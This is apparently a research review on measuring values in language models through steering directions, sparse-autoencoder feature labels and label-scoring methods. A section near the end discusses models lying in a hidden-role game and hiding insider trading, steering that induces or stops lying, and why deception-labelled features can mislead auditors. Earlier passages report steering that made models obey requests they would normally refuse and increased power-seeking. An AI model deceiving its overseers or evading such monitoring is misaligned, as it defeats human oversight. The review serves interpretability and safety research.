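About 97% of the examples come from Touché23-ValueEval, a collection of arguments from sources such as newspaper editorials and online political debates, in which crowdworkers marked the values each argument appeals to. Abootorabi and colleagues turned each argument's conclusion into a question and used the human-written supporting reason as the positive answer. Google's Gemma 4 26B wrote the negative answers and then filtered out the poor ones. The researchers checked 100 of the generated answers by hand and found 89 valid.

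They describe the negative answers as value-neutral, but the six strategies in their appendix are mostly ways of arguing against the positive answer. Gemma had to object that a policy is impractical, dispute the facts, give a counterexample, point to side effects in another area, say that existing institutions already handle the problem, or deny that the value is relevant. The contrast is therefore between a person's argument for something and Gemma's argument against it.

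Subtracting the average of the 20 directions should remove most of this difference, because the difference is present for every value. But Gemma can write different kinds of objections for different values, and subtracting the average doesn't remove the effect of that. Suppose someone defends a fishing ban to protect the sea, and Gemma replies that the ban would ruin local businesses. The direction for protecting nature would then partly point away from wealth, which is far from protecting nature on the circle. Some of the opposition between values would therefore come from which values Gemma treats as conflicting when it writes objections.

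Overlapping labels may matter even more. The Touché collection has 9,324 arguments but supplied 25,517 examples, so each argument must have been used for at least 2.7 values on average. If crowdworkers often gave the same argument two neighbouring labels, such as conformity and security, the directions for those values come partly from the same texts and will be similar in any model.

Abootorabi and colleagues tested this by preferring arguments with a single label. The correlation for SAS on Qwen fell from 0.51 to 0.31, and for CAA from 0.46 to 0.32. Even then, only about half of the examples had a single label, because some values had too few single-label arguments. They note that the correlation for raw activations also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12, and attribute the drop partly to the different mix of texts. But they computed the raw-activation baseline from the positive answers, so overlapping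 labels would inflate it too. The correlation for SAS fell less on a fresh sample (to 0.45) and on paraphrased texts (to 0.44), so the circularity is unlikely to depend on particular wordings.

### What a circle is evidence of

A circle in the target's activations could reflect the target's own values, its knowledge of how people talk about values, or the structure of the texts. Such a circle is poor evidence of the target's own values because Schwartz's circle describes how values relate to one another, not which ones a person puts first. Someone who values adventure most and someone who values safety most both fit the same circle.

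Two further results suggest that the directions reflect what a model knows about values rather than the values it holds. The circle is clearer in the base version of Qwen, which has learned to continue text by all sorts of authors, than in the instruction-tuned version, which has a more settled character. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted an "evil" direction from OLMo 3 after less than 1% of its pretraining, and directions from early in pretraining still steered the finished assistant. A model at that stage has learned something about cruel characters but has not been trained to behave as an assistant.

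A network can also learn to arrange values in Schwartz's circle just from training to judge whether behaviour fits them. In *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* (2026), researchers trained a verifier to do this, and its internal representations of the values then matched the circle's order with a score of 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match.

Researchers could test how much of the circularity comes from the texts by computing the same 20 directions without the target model, for example from word counts or a simple text-embedding model. If those directions also correlate at about 0.5 with the theory, the result is weak evidence about Qwen. *What does ChatGPT return about human values?* (2023) used a related approach, checking whether the value words in ChatGPT's output alone reproduced Schwartz's structure. Abootorabi and colleagues report no such baseline.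 Their raw-activation baseline can't replace it because it still depends on what the target model has learned.

Yeste and Rosso used two other controls that would be easy to apply to *Steering Geometry*. While building a classifier that detects values in sentences, they compared the true circle with a circle in random order and with a map based on how often the labels occur together. Adding the true circle to the classifier's training helped no more than adding the random one. When they used the circle after training to choose between possible sets of labels, only the true order made the chosen sets more consistent with the theory. The co-occurrence map would be the more informative control for *Steering Geometry*, since it would show directly how much of the correlation the overlapping labels can explain.

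Separating knowledge from values requires changing the model. Researchers could train two copies of one model to have opposite priorities, one putting security first and the other adventure, and compute the directions in both from the same texts. If the directions form the same circle in both copies but the copies make different choices, the circle reflects something other than the values that guide those choices.

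Geng and colleagues made the same kind of inference for 385 personality traits, with better controls. They compared how similar the traits' directions are in Qwen2.5-7B with how similar the traits are in millions of human ratings of fictional characters, and found a correlation of 0.77. The correlation was still 0.71 after they removed pairs of traits that people treat as near-synonyms. *Steering Geometry* would benefit from a similar check, because 11 of its 190 pairs consist of two subdivisions of a single value, such as personal and societal security.

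Geng and colleagues had also put characters' names in the prompts, choosing for each trait the characters whom people had rated highest and lowest. Traits that people see as related would therefore often share characters, which alone could make the model's directions similar. On 220 traits for which they could compare the methods, the correlation was 0.78 with names and 0.64 without them, so the names apparently explain some of the match, but most of it remains. Geng and colleagues conclude that the structure is latent in language, but do not claim that the model uses it.

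Their study also shows a problem with the very small p-values in *Steering Geometry*, such as $8.5 \times 10^{-14}$ for the best result. The standard test treats the 190 pairs as independent, but they come from only 20 directions, each of which appears in 19 pairs. Geng and colleagues instead shuffled the traits thousands of times and counted how often a shuffled order matched the human data as well as the real order did. A correlation of 0.51 would probably pass this kind of test, but it is less clear whether correlations around 0.2 would.

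Other datasets deliberately build in the opposition between regions of the circle. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) had a model write dilemmas between two values, always from different regions, with a short answer for each side. This suits their purpose of adapting advice to a user's priorities. But it would be a mistake to compute directions from these answers and then present the opposition as a discovery about the target model.

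### Steering one value and measuring the others

Similarity between directions doesn't show that the model uses them, so Abootorabi and colleagues also steered toward each value and measured how often the model chose the positive answer for each of the other 19. They adjusted for some values being easier to steer with and some being easier to improve. With the four difference-based methods, steering tended to help neighbouring values and hurt distant ones. On Qwen, the rank correlation between closeness on the circle and the average effect ranged from 0.33 to 0.83 for these methods and from 0.08 to 0.20 for the optimised ones. On Llama, it ranged from 0.43 to 0.99 for the difference-based methods and was negative for the optimised ones.

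This is evidence that the directions affect the model's choices, which the similarities alone could not provide. We can't tell from it whether they do so as values or as subjects of argument, because the test questions come from the same dataset. The positive answer is again a person's argument, and the negative one is again Gemma's objection. An argument with two labels might also help build the direction for one value and then test the other. If the directions for conformity and security are similar, we should expect this result anyway, because adding one partly amounts to adding the other, whatever the reason for the similarity.

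The test is also small, with about 20 questions per value, so a single changed answer moves the accuracy by about 5 points. Across the seven methods and two models, a method's match to the circle had a correlation of 0.84 with these wider effects, only slightly higher than the 0.78 for its accuracy on the target value. A better test would measure the model's decisions in situations from outside this dataset, such as how it divides money or whether it breaks a rule to help someone.

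### When the target model writes its own examples

Han and colleagues had the target model, rather than another model, answer 26,334 questions that real users had asked chatbots. It answered them once without special instructions and once with instructions to prioritise a particular value. GPT-4o-mini then sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. This gave two directions, which Han and colleagues call intrinsic and prompted, for each of Schwartz's ten values.

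The two directions for a value overlap only partly. Han and colleagues split each pair into an axis the directions share and an axis along which they differ. The ten shared axes form a pattern close to Schwartz's four regions, while the ten difference axes do not. The sorter, GPT-4o-mini, could still have contributed to this pattern. If it tends to mark the same answers as both benevolent and universalist, those two directions will be similar, as with the crowdworkers' labels. The subjects of the questions could also have contributed, since the answers respond to different questions and an answer about door locks is more likely to express security than one about poetry.

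Han and colleagues computed a difference axis for each of ten values by subtracting the intrinsic direction from the prompted one. The axes pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.476. Steering along their average made models more likely to follow instructions, including ones they would normally refuse, and improved their performance on an unrelated translation task. A direction computed from answers to "act as someone who values tradition" therefore seems to represent some general obedience as well as tradition. Persona vectors could have the same problem, because they also depend on instructions to show a trait.

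Obedience may also explain part of why prompted directions raise scores more than intrinsic ones. On a values questionnaire with a six-point scale, steering Qwen2.5-7B with prompted directions raised its English scores by 2.44 points on average, compared with 1.86 for intrinsic directions. When Han and colleagues removed the part of the prompted direction that lies along the intrinsic one, it still raised the scores by 1.31 points. After the reverse operation, the intrinsic direction raised them by only 0.23.

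Han and colleagues' best evidence about behavior comes from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based adventure games. Steering toward power increased power-seeking and ethical violations in the games, and steering toward benevolence reduced both. This evidence covers only two of the ten values, but it tests choices in situations that the researchers did not create.

### Testing directions on texts that people labelled

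In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) use a different theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They started from a standard set of short scenarios written by psychologists, had GPT-5 mini expand it to about 200 scenarios per concern, and had people check the additions. They also included breaches of ordinary social convention in the same format, so a direction that separates cruelty from bad manners has to represent more than the fact that somebody did something wrong.

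Yu and colleagues then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had written and labelled, which they had not used to compute the directions. In all seven base models, posts about each of the five concerns scored higher on the matching direction than other posts did. GPT-5 mini's writing style can't explain this, so it is good evidence that the models represent these concerns as value concepts. Some of the differences are small, though. For the weakest cases, they report only that a matching post scores higher than another post more than 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

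*Steering Geometry* reports that the circle weakens after instruction tuning, but it compared the untuned and tuned versions of only one model, Qwen3.5-9B. Yu and colleagues compared seven such pairs. Tuning weakened the separation for all five concerns in Qwen2.5-7B, but strengthened it for care in Llama 3.1 8B and for sanctity in Mistral 7B. The weakening may therefore have more to do with how Qwen models are trained than with instruction tuning in general.

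Yu and colleagues also steered all 14 models and measured their answers to a moral questionnaire written by psychologists. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, the scores rose roughly in proportion to the steering strength. This test avoids one of the main sources of circularity in the persona-vector studies because neither the questionnaire nor the numerical ratings depended on a judge model. But a model that agrees more strongly that compassion matters may still treat people exactly as it did before.

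## Writing labels for value features

The label an explainer writes for an SAE feature depends on the evidence it receives, the instructions in the prompt, and how it interprets words such as "fairness".

### Which texts the explainer reads

Studies that follow the standard procedure show the explainer very different numbers of activating texts. Paulo and colleagues used 40 snippets per feature, while *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) used the top five sentences to match common practice.

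Five examples are often enough to label a feature about Rwanda, but they can easily produce the wrong label for a value feature. Suppose a feature fires on all sorts of complaints about unfair treatment, and most strongly on court reports because they repeat the relevant words. If the explainer is given five court reports, "legal disputes" and "fairness" fit them equally well, so the choice depends on which theme is more salient to the explainer. Some weaker examples, such as a child complaining about bedtime, would show that "fairness" is the better label, and some researchers do include examples from the lower part of a feature's activation range.

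The corpus also limits which features get a label. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that up to 29% of the features in some SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 were "dead", meaning they had never fired on the texts used by Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE features and their labels. The researchers sampled 1,850 dead features and tried to activate them with prompts based on the words each feature promotes or suppresses. This worked for 62% of the sampled features in the activations passed between layers and 9% of those in the feed-forward blocks.

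Most of these successes are weak evidence about how the features behave on ordinary text. In 73% of them, the prompt was only a start-of-text marker and one other token, and a prompt written by a language model activated the feature in only 12%. But they do show that a feature that doesn't activate on one corpus can still activate on other inputs. For example, a feature that matters mainly when a chat model refuses a request might rarely activate on web pages.

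### Labels from the feature's effect on outputs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also wrote labels without looking at activating texts. One of their methods, VocabProj, multiplies the feature's direction $\mathbf{v}_f$ by the matrix $W_U$ that the target model uses to turn its final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

$$\mathbf{w} = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{v}_f)$$

LayerNorm is the rescaling step the model normally applies before this calculation. The highest numbers in $\mathbf{w}$ belong to the tokens the feature promotes most, and the lowest to those it suppresses most. GPT-4o mini then writes a label from the top and bottom 50 tokens. The other method, TokenChange, measures the feature's effect by experiment: the researchers run the model on 32 random prompts, hold the feature at a high value, and give the explainer the tokens whose scores change the most.

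Input-based labels were better at predicting which texts activate a feature, while output-based labels were better at describing the feature's effect on the model's outputs. To test this effect, the researchers amplified the feature while the model continued openings such as "I think". A judge model then had to pick the set of texts that matched the label from three sets, two of which came from randomly chosen features. For SAE features in the activations between Gemma 2's layers, the judge chose correctly 49% of the time with input-based labels, 57% with VocabProj and 55% with TokenChange, compared with 33% by chance. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence usually did best on both tests.

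One feature in the study fires mainly on text about business and financial competition, and it promotes words about war. Its input-based and output-based labels together suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither label would suggest alone. The researchers compared the two labels by hand for 100 features whose labels had passed both tests. They judged 41% of the pairs similar. In 23%, each label described a different part of a larger meaning, and in another 23% the output-based label was a more general version of the input-based one. The labels in the remaining 13% had no clear relation.

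A value feature could easily respond to one kind of text and promote another. For example, it might fire on complaints about unfair treatment and make the words of an apology more likely. The label "fairness" would then describe the complaints but not the feature's effect on the model's output.

Output-based labels reduce the influence of whoever chooses the texts. VocabProj uses no texts and derives its list of words from the target's weights. But the explainer still has to interpret that list, and words are ambiguous without context: "fair" can describe a verdict, the weather or someone's hair. The method also works only for features whose effect shows up in particular words. A feature that makes a model divide a bonus equally might promote nothing more distinctive than the number 50, which no explainer would label as fairness. An output-based label is therefore closer to evidence of a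 disposition than an input-based one, but it mostly describes changes in wording.

### Labels that allow several meanings

An explainer that has to write one label will look for one concept, even if the feature has several. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, introduced a method that gives each feature several labels. PRISM takes 1,000 web excerpts of 512 tokens from the top 1% of a feature's activity. A text-embedding model turns each excerpt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and PRISM uses these numbers to sort the excerpts into five groups. Gemini 1.5 Pro then labels each group from its 20 most active excerpts, with the most active tokens in brackets. The smaller explainers the researchers tried wrote poor or generic labels.

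OpenAI had marked one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning. PRISM gave it separate labels for quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

Labelling each group of excerpts separately should help with a value such as fairness, since equal shares, reward for merit and proper procedure could each get its own label. This depends on how the embedding model groups the excerpts. If it groups them by subject, the labels may be "fairness in sport", "fairness at work" and "fairness in taxation", and each group may mix different standards of fairness. PRISM also ranks excerpts by the feature's average activity over all 512 tokens, so an excerpt in which the feature fires strongly only on the word "unjust" would rank low.

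Kopf and colleagues measured how often a text written to fit a label activates the feature more than an unrelated text does. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five labels scored 0.85 and OpenAI's single label scored 0.64. But this compares the best of five labels with a single one, and PRISM's average label scored 0.65. For SAE features in Gemma 2, even the best of the five scored 0.54, while a single label that combined input and output evidence scored 0.58. PRISM's advantage is therefore much clearer for neurons than for SAE features, which are what researchers now mostly label.

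One of the study's researchers also labelled the groups of excerpts for six features, using the same excerpts as Gemini but without seeing its labels. The researcher and Gemini mostly agreed on whether a feature had one meaning or several, but for one neuron the researcher wrote labels such as "separation" and "encryption" where Gemini had written "recollection" and "personal experiences".

### Training an explainer on activations

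The methods so far don't penalize an explainer for writing a plausible but wrong label. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained explainers to avoid such labels. As with a verbalizer, they add the feature's direction to the explainer's activations, and the explainer writes a label from that without reading any example texts.

The researchers first trained the explainer to imitate thousands of Neuronpedia labels written by GPT-4o mini. The explainer then wrote six candidate labels for each of several thousand new features. Another language model wrote four texts to fit each candidate, and the researchers ran the target model on them. A candidate's score was the feature's highest activation on any of its four texts. The researchers then trained the explainer to prefer the best-scoring label over a weaker but plausible one, and repeated the process once.

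One feature in Llama 3.1 8B fires on the word "Hates" in film titles. GPT-5 labelled it as third-person verbs ending in "-s", but a sentence with "checks" and "signs" did not activate it. The trained explainer identified the film titles.

For one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers had a language model write ten new sentences from each label and counted how many activated the feature to at least half of its recorded maximum. The share was 34% for GPT-4o mini's labels, 54% for GPT-5's, 56% for Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 58% for the trained explainer's. The trained explainer was a version of Llama 3.1 8B, so feedback from the activations largely made up for its smaller size. The gap between GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 also shows how much a label depends on which model writes it.

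Training also made the explainer less likely to give many different features the same vague label. Among pairs of features with very different directions, 15.9% had unusually similar labels on Neuronpedia, compared with 3.7% when the trained explainer wrote the labels. This would be useful for values, where a word such as "ethics" could be attached to hundreds of unrelated features.

The scoring rule favours narrow labels because it counts only the most successful of the four texts. A label that names one strong trigger can therefore score as well as one that describes everything the feature responds to. When He and colleagues raised the number of candidates from two to ten, the labels became better at producing texts that activate the feature but worse at describing its effect on outputs. They concluded that strong activation trades off against broader meaning. For example, a feature might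 respond to many kinds of unfairness, but most strongly to lawsuits over racial discrimination. A label that mentioned only the lawsuits would be accurate but incomplete, and an auditor searching for "fairness" could miss the feature.

Scores based on the target's activations can only rank the candidate labels that the explainer proposes. If the explainer never proposes "equal shares", that label cannot be selected. The model that writes the four texts also has to interpret the label, so a narrow idea of fairness can still influence the result at that step.

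### Agents that revise their labels

An agent can revise a label after seeing it fail. The agent in Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) starts with an ordinary label, writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, and runs them through the target model. It then proposes new versions of the label based on where it failed. If two labels with different meanings have about equal support, the agent reports both.

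The agent works well in some cases. The original label for one feature described expressions of knowledge and understanding about technology. After testing, the agent found that the feature fires on informal French, which the original label did not mention.

Overall, the rankings don't show that a typical revision is better than the original label. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ranked each original label against its revisions on seven measures. A revision came first for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini ran the agent, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each original was ranked against up to four revisions. If all five labels were equally good, a revision would come first 80% of the time. The results for Gemini and Claude are close to that, and GPT-4o mini's original labels came first more often than chance would predict.

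Revision should reduce the influence of the explainer's first impression, since the agent has to test it. It helps less when the model's concept is mistaken, because the same model writes the tests. An agent that understands fairness as equal shares might test its label on a text about siblings splitting a cake and, as a control, one about siblings baking a cake. It would probably not include a text about a salesperson whose larger bonus everyone considers fair. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando say that models tend to write less informative tests for abstract features. Four of their seven measures also rely on a language model's judgement of whether texts fit the label.

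### How models confuse one value with another

All these methods need a model that can tell similar values apart. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, tested this ability with 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values. Each model named the value a text most clearly expressed and two alternatives. Across the 20 models in the main analysis, the first choice was correct 68.3% of the time, and the correct value was among the three choices 89.2% of the time.

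The errors were far from random. About half of them were between neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle, roughly twice as many as the models' general preferences for certain labels would predict. Several confusions also went mainly in one direction:

| Correct value | Model's first choice | Rate | Reverse error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
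| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |

In the texts that most models got wrong, they typically read concern for everyone as kindness between individuals. For example, they might read a demand for equal access to hospitals as a story about caring for the sick. The difference matters a lot to a safety auditor because a model can be kind to the person it is talking to while ignoring everyone else.

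Part of this asymmetry may come from the word "benevolence", which in ordinary English covers kindness to anyone, not just one's own group. The prompt contained only the names of the values, while the human annotators had definitions and examples, so we can't tell from the study how many of these errors a definition would have prevented. Someone labelling features could easily test this by adding definitions to the explainer's prompt.

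Individual models varied widely around these averages. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B read universalism as benevolence in 80% of cases, while Gemma 4 26B made comparatively few such errors and had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.9%. One model usually read hedonism as stimulation, and another usually did the reverse. Errors were hardly more alike within model families (average similarity 0.634) than between them (0.621), so choosing a scorer from a different company doesn't guarantee that it will make different mistakes from the explainer. It would be better to give both models a test like this one and compare their errors directly.

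Two human annotators independently chose the same value for only 62.4% of the texts. Individual annotators matched the reference answer 78.1% of the time, more often than the average model, but they had the definitions to help them. The reference answers came from models. Chetvergov and colleagues kept only texts on which a specialised value classifier and GPT-4.1 mini agreed, about a third of those that both had labelled, and then took the highest-scoring ones for each value. This probably made the test easier for models than ordinary text would be. On the 611 texts where both annotators agreed with the reference answer, the models' accuracy rose only to 70.6% and the main confusions remained, so bad reference answers don't fully explain the errors.

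The study measures how models read texts and doesn't test how they label features. Labelling is easier in some ways, because the explainer sees many texts at once and can write "concern for others" instead of choosing one of ten words. If it misreads six of 20 texts about universalism as benevolence, it may still notice what all 20 have in common, though a model that misreads 80% of them probably won't.

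Such errors also affect summaries. The 1,000 texts were balanced, but the models' answers overstated the values in the openness-to-change region by 4.9 percentage points and understated those in the conservation region by 3.0. A model that sorted thousands of features by value could produce a similar imbalance even if the target had none.

### Morals written by people and by models

An explainer and a person can also disagree about whether a text expresses a value at all. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) compared the morals that people and models draw from stories. They took summaries of 14 novels from different countries and translated each into 14 languages. People wrote 588 morals for them, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 392. The same two models then marked which of Schwartz's ten values each moral expressed, if any.

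The annotating models found no value at all in many of the human morals, but in very few of those written by models:

| Annotating model | Human morals with no value | Model-written morals with no value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.8% | 0.1% |

The gap has the same direction whichever model annotates, so it is not a quirk of one annotator. It could well be a real difference between the texts. One person's moral for a Korean novel was "Fate takes strange paths", whereas GPT-4o wrote that self-sacrifice can bring great love, which is much easier to connect to a value. Wu and Piper also removed about 12% of the human morals because they looked too much like a model's writing, which may have widened the gap. Both annotating models may also be better at recognising values that are phrased as a model would phrase them, and no people checked the value annotations.

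Either explanation would cause a problem for feature labels. Several of the methods above test a label on texts that a model wrote to fit it. If models write about values more explicitly than people do, a feature that responds only to explicit moral vocabulary will pass as a general feature for the value. It might stay inactive when a person describes an injustice without naming it.

The choice of annotator also made a big difference. On the same human morals, GPT-4o was more than seven times as likely as Gemini to find no value, although the two models agreed on 85.3% of their yes-or-no judgements. Even with agreement this high, a count of "features related to values" could change a great deal depending on which model did the counting.

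### Deception labels and a lie detector

In the hidden-role game in *The Secret Agenda*, most features with deception labels stayed inactive while Gemma lied. The labels also did poorly on selected examples from an earlier experiment in which a model posing as a stockbroker hid its insider trading.

Turning down such features in Llama 3.3 70B did not stop the lying either, but DeLeeuw and colleagues found a few exceptions among the more than 100 features they adjusted. Suppressing three features at once occasionally stopped the lying, but made the model's answers much less coherent. Turning up a feature labelled "People falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie in prompts where it otherwise didn't, so that label had some connection to lying. Turning up a feature whose label is about articles and linking words in formal declarations made the model confess in the style of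 a public apology, though someone searching the labels for honesty would have had no reason to pick that one.

Another experiment seems to contradict these results. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) built a lie detector for Llama 3.1 8B from 1,598 SAE features that they chose by label. For each answer, they computed every feature's maximum, minimum and average activity. They then fitted a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each of these numbers, to answers already marked as truthful or deceptive. The detector's AUC was 0.903, meaning a randomly chosen lie scored higher than a randomly chosen truthful answer about 90% of the time.

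Both results can be right because the detector needs only feature activity that differs between lies and truthful answers, even if the features' labels are inaccurate. The regression learns from the known examples how to weight each feature, so it can give a negative weight to a feature labelled "deception" that is more active during truthful answers. But an auditor who watches the same feature and expects it to fire during a lie will be misled.

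Many weak signals can also add up to a strong one. Suppose that each of $n$ independent features is slightly more active on lies, by $d$ standard deviations, and that its activity follows a bell curve. If the detector adds them up, then

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $d = 0.15$, one feature has an AUC of 0.54, which is nearly useless, while 150 such features together reach 0.90. Real SAE features are neither independent nor bell-shaped, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how a good detector can be built from features that would each look unresponsive to an auditor.

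The experiments also involved different kinds of lies. In the game, the model itself lied to win. In the dataset that Cundy and Gleave used, other language models had written a truthful and a deceptive answer to each question, and Llama only had to process them. An answer counted as deceptive if it contradicted information given earlier in the conversation. The detector therefore shows that Llama's activations differ between answers that contradict the context and answers that don't, but it doesn't show that the activations reveal Llama's own intention to deceive.

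It is also unclear how much the labels contributed. Cundy and Gleave selected features by searching the labels for a long list of keywords, which included "lying" and "fraud" but also "honest", "evidence", "probable" and "juggle". A detector trained on the raw activations, with no features or labels, did much better than the one that used the selected features, with an AUC of 0.993. It still did better when both were trained on only 300 marked answers, when a relevant set of features should help most.

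DeLeeuw and colleagues found something similar without using feature labels. They gave 149 prompts about insider trading to a version of Llama 70B and compared the SAE activity for responses that made the trade with that for refusals. The two groups formed visibly separate clusters. In a smaller Llama model whose features did have labels, the features that differed most had labels about quantities in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. These labels describe the subject and format of the prompts, and none refers to deception. The separation may therefore reflect the wording of the prompts as much as any decision to break the rules.

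Two further tests would show whether the deception labels are useful. Researchers could train the same detector on 1,598 randomly chosen features, matched for how often they fire. If its AUC were also about 0.90, choosing features by their labels would have added nothing. They could also fit the detector to the written answers and then apply it, without refitting, to a model that is lying in the hidden-role game.

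## Scoring the labels: what each method measures

Most scoring methods use the target model's activations as the correct answers for the scorer to predict. Some use the scorer's own reading of the texts instead. In others, researchers change the feature and look at what the target writes. A label can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it.

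### Simulation

In simulation, the method OpenAI's team used in 2023, the scorer reads the label and a text and predicts how active the feature is on each token. The score is the correlation between the predictions $s_t$ and the real activations $a_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})(a_t - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and 0 means they are unrelated.

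Simulation gives a high score to a label that picks out the right tokens, but it can also give a high score to a label that is too broad. EleutherAI, a research group that released an open-source labelling procedure in 2024, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". If the label just mentions the word "stop", the scorer will mark every "stop", and the score can still be high if the test contains few uses of the word outside those phrases. Paulo and colleagues point out that researchers have traditionally run simulation only on texts that activate the feature, which makes such a test likely. Similarly, the label "moral criticism" could score well on a feature for unfairness, because in texts about unfair treatment the same words often express both the criticism and the complaint of unfairness.

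Simulation is also expensive. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70B would cost at least $3,600 by simulation, compared with $588 by detection.

### Detection and fuzzing

In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and says whether each one activates the feature. A common way to score the answers is balanced accuracy:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{activating passages accepted}}{\text{all activating passages}} + \frac{\text{silent passages rejected}}{\text{all silent passages}}\right)$$

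Guessing gives 0.5. Some studies report AUC, which is the same number when every answer is a plain yes or no.

A label can score well on detection if it describes the right kind of passage, even if it is wrong about which words matter. Fuzzing tests the label on specific words by marking some tokens in each passage and asking the scorer whether they activate the feature. The same label can score very differently on the two tests. Paulo and colleagues describe a label for verbs that link a subject to additional information, often in a formal tone. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the scorer could recognise the right verbs once they were marked, but only 0.43 on detection, because such verbs appear in nearly every passage. Another label, for web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because the scorer could recognise a web address but not identify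 which part of it activated the feature.

If a feature fires on "deserve" and "owed" only in complaints about pay, the value label "words about what people are due" might pass fuzzing but fail detection because it leaves out the context of pay.

Yes-or-no tests also don't measure whether a label predicts how strongly a feature fires. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) introduced a score, DAME, that does. The scorer reads three texts, one each from the low, middle and high parts of the feature's activation range, and ranks them by activation using only the label. The score is the share of rankings that are exactly right, and guessing would get one in six. Zhang and Wang built 80 synthetic features and paired each correct label with one that swapped the strong and middling triggers. Under both labels, the feature should fire on the same texts. The correct label scored higher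 on DAME for all 80 features, on a version of simulation with activations sorted into bins for 67, and on each yes-or-no score for at most 22.

How strongly a feature responds matters for values because a feature might respond faintly to bad manners and strongly to persecution. The label "wrongdoing" would pass detection, but a reader would probably want to know which kind of wrongdoing the feature mainly tracks. Zhang and Wang also applied DAME to features from more than 600 SAEs. The quarter of features that account for most of an SAE's activity averaged 61.8%, compared with 64.1% for the rest, so the labels an auditor encounters most often are slightly worse than average.

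### Random texts and hard negatives

A detection test usually draws its non-activating passages at random from a large corpus, which makes the test much too easy for some wrong labels to pass.

As an illustration, suppose a feature fires on five texts about equal treatment, such as demands for equal access to hospitals, and the explainer labels it "concern for others". The scorer accepts all five, and also accepts one of five random texts. The balanced accuracy is

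$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{5}{5} + \tfrac{4}{5}\right) = 0.90$$

Now replace the random texts with five about kindness to friends, on which the feature is silent. These texts fit the label too, so the scorer accepts all of them:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{5}{5} + \tfrac{0}{5}\right) = 0.50$$

The label now does no better than guessing, although neither it nor the feature has changed. The texts about kindness are hard negatives, meaning that they fit a plausible but wrong label without activating the feature.

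In this example, the explainer and the scorer both confuse equal treatment with personal kindness, which Chetvergov and colleagues found models often do. The confusion rarely lowers the label's score on random texts, because hardly any of them are about kindness. If one passage in 1,000 is about kindness to friends, a test with five random passages has a 0.5% chance of including one, and a test with 100 has about a 10% chance. Hard negatives test the scorer on the cases where the shared concept differs from the feature. The correct answers come from the target's activations, so agreement between the two models doesn't raise the label's score.

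Hard negatives don't reveal every error that the explainer and scorer share. They expose a misleading label when the scorer reads it more broadly than the feature warrants. In the earlier example, however, the explainer and scorer both understood fairness as equal shares. The text about the salesperson's bonus is a hard negative for the label "fairness", but the scorer correctly predicts that the feature won't activate, so the label passes. The label would still mislead human readers who understand fairness more broadly, so someone with a different idea of fairness has to do the scoring.

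A language model could write the hard negatives, but EleutherAI found that models are not very good at writing texts that almost contain a concept. A mistaken concept can also limit which texts the model produces, as it can with agents that test their own labels. EleutherAI also tried using texts that activate other features with similar directions in the same SAE. This avoids circularity better, because the choice of texts doesn't depend on any explainer's concepts. Two similar features may fire on the same text, so researchers have to check that the feature they are testing does not fire on the chosen texts. Paulo and colleagues cite earlier work in which many labels could not distinguish a feature from its close neighbours.

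Balanced accuracy is misleading in another way because it gives activating and non-activating passages equal total weight, whereas most SAE features are active on less than 0.1% of the data. Suppose the feature in the example fires on 100 of 100,000 passages. A scorer that accepts every activating passage and a fifth of the others will accept 20,080 passages. The label's balanced accuracy is then 0.90, but only about 1 in 200 of the accepted passages activates the feature.

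### Purity and the other FADE measures

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) scores each label on clarity, responsiveness, purity and faithfulness, because a label can fail in several ways that one number would hide. The first three measures are about the texts that activate a feature.

For clarity, a language model writes texts that fit the label, and the researchers run the target model on them and on random natural texts. Let AUC be the chance that a text written to fit the label activates the feature more than a random one does. Then

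$$\text{clarity} = |2 \times \text{AUC} - 1|$$

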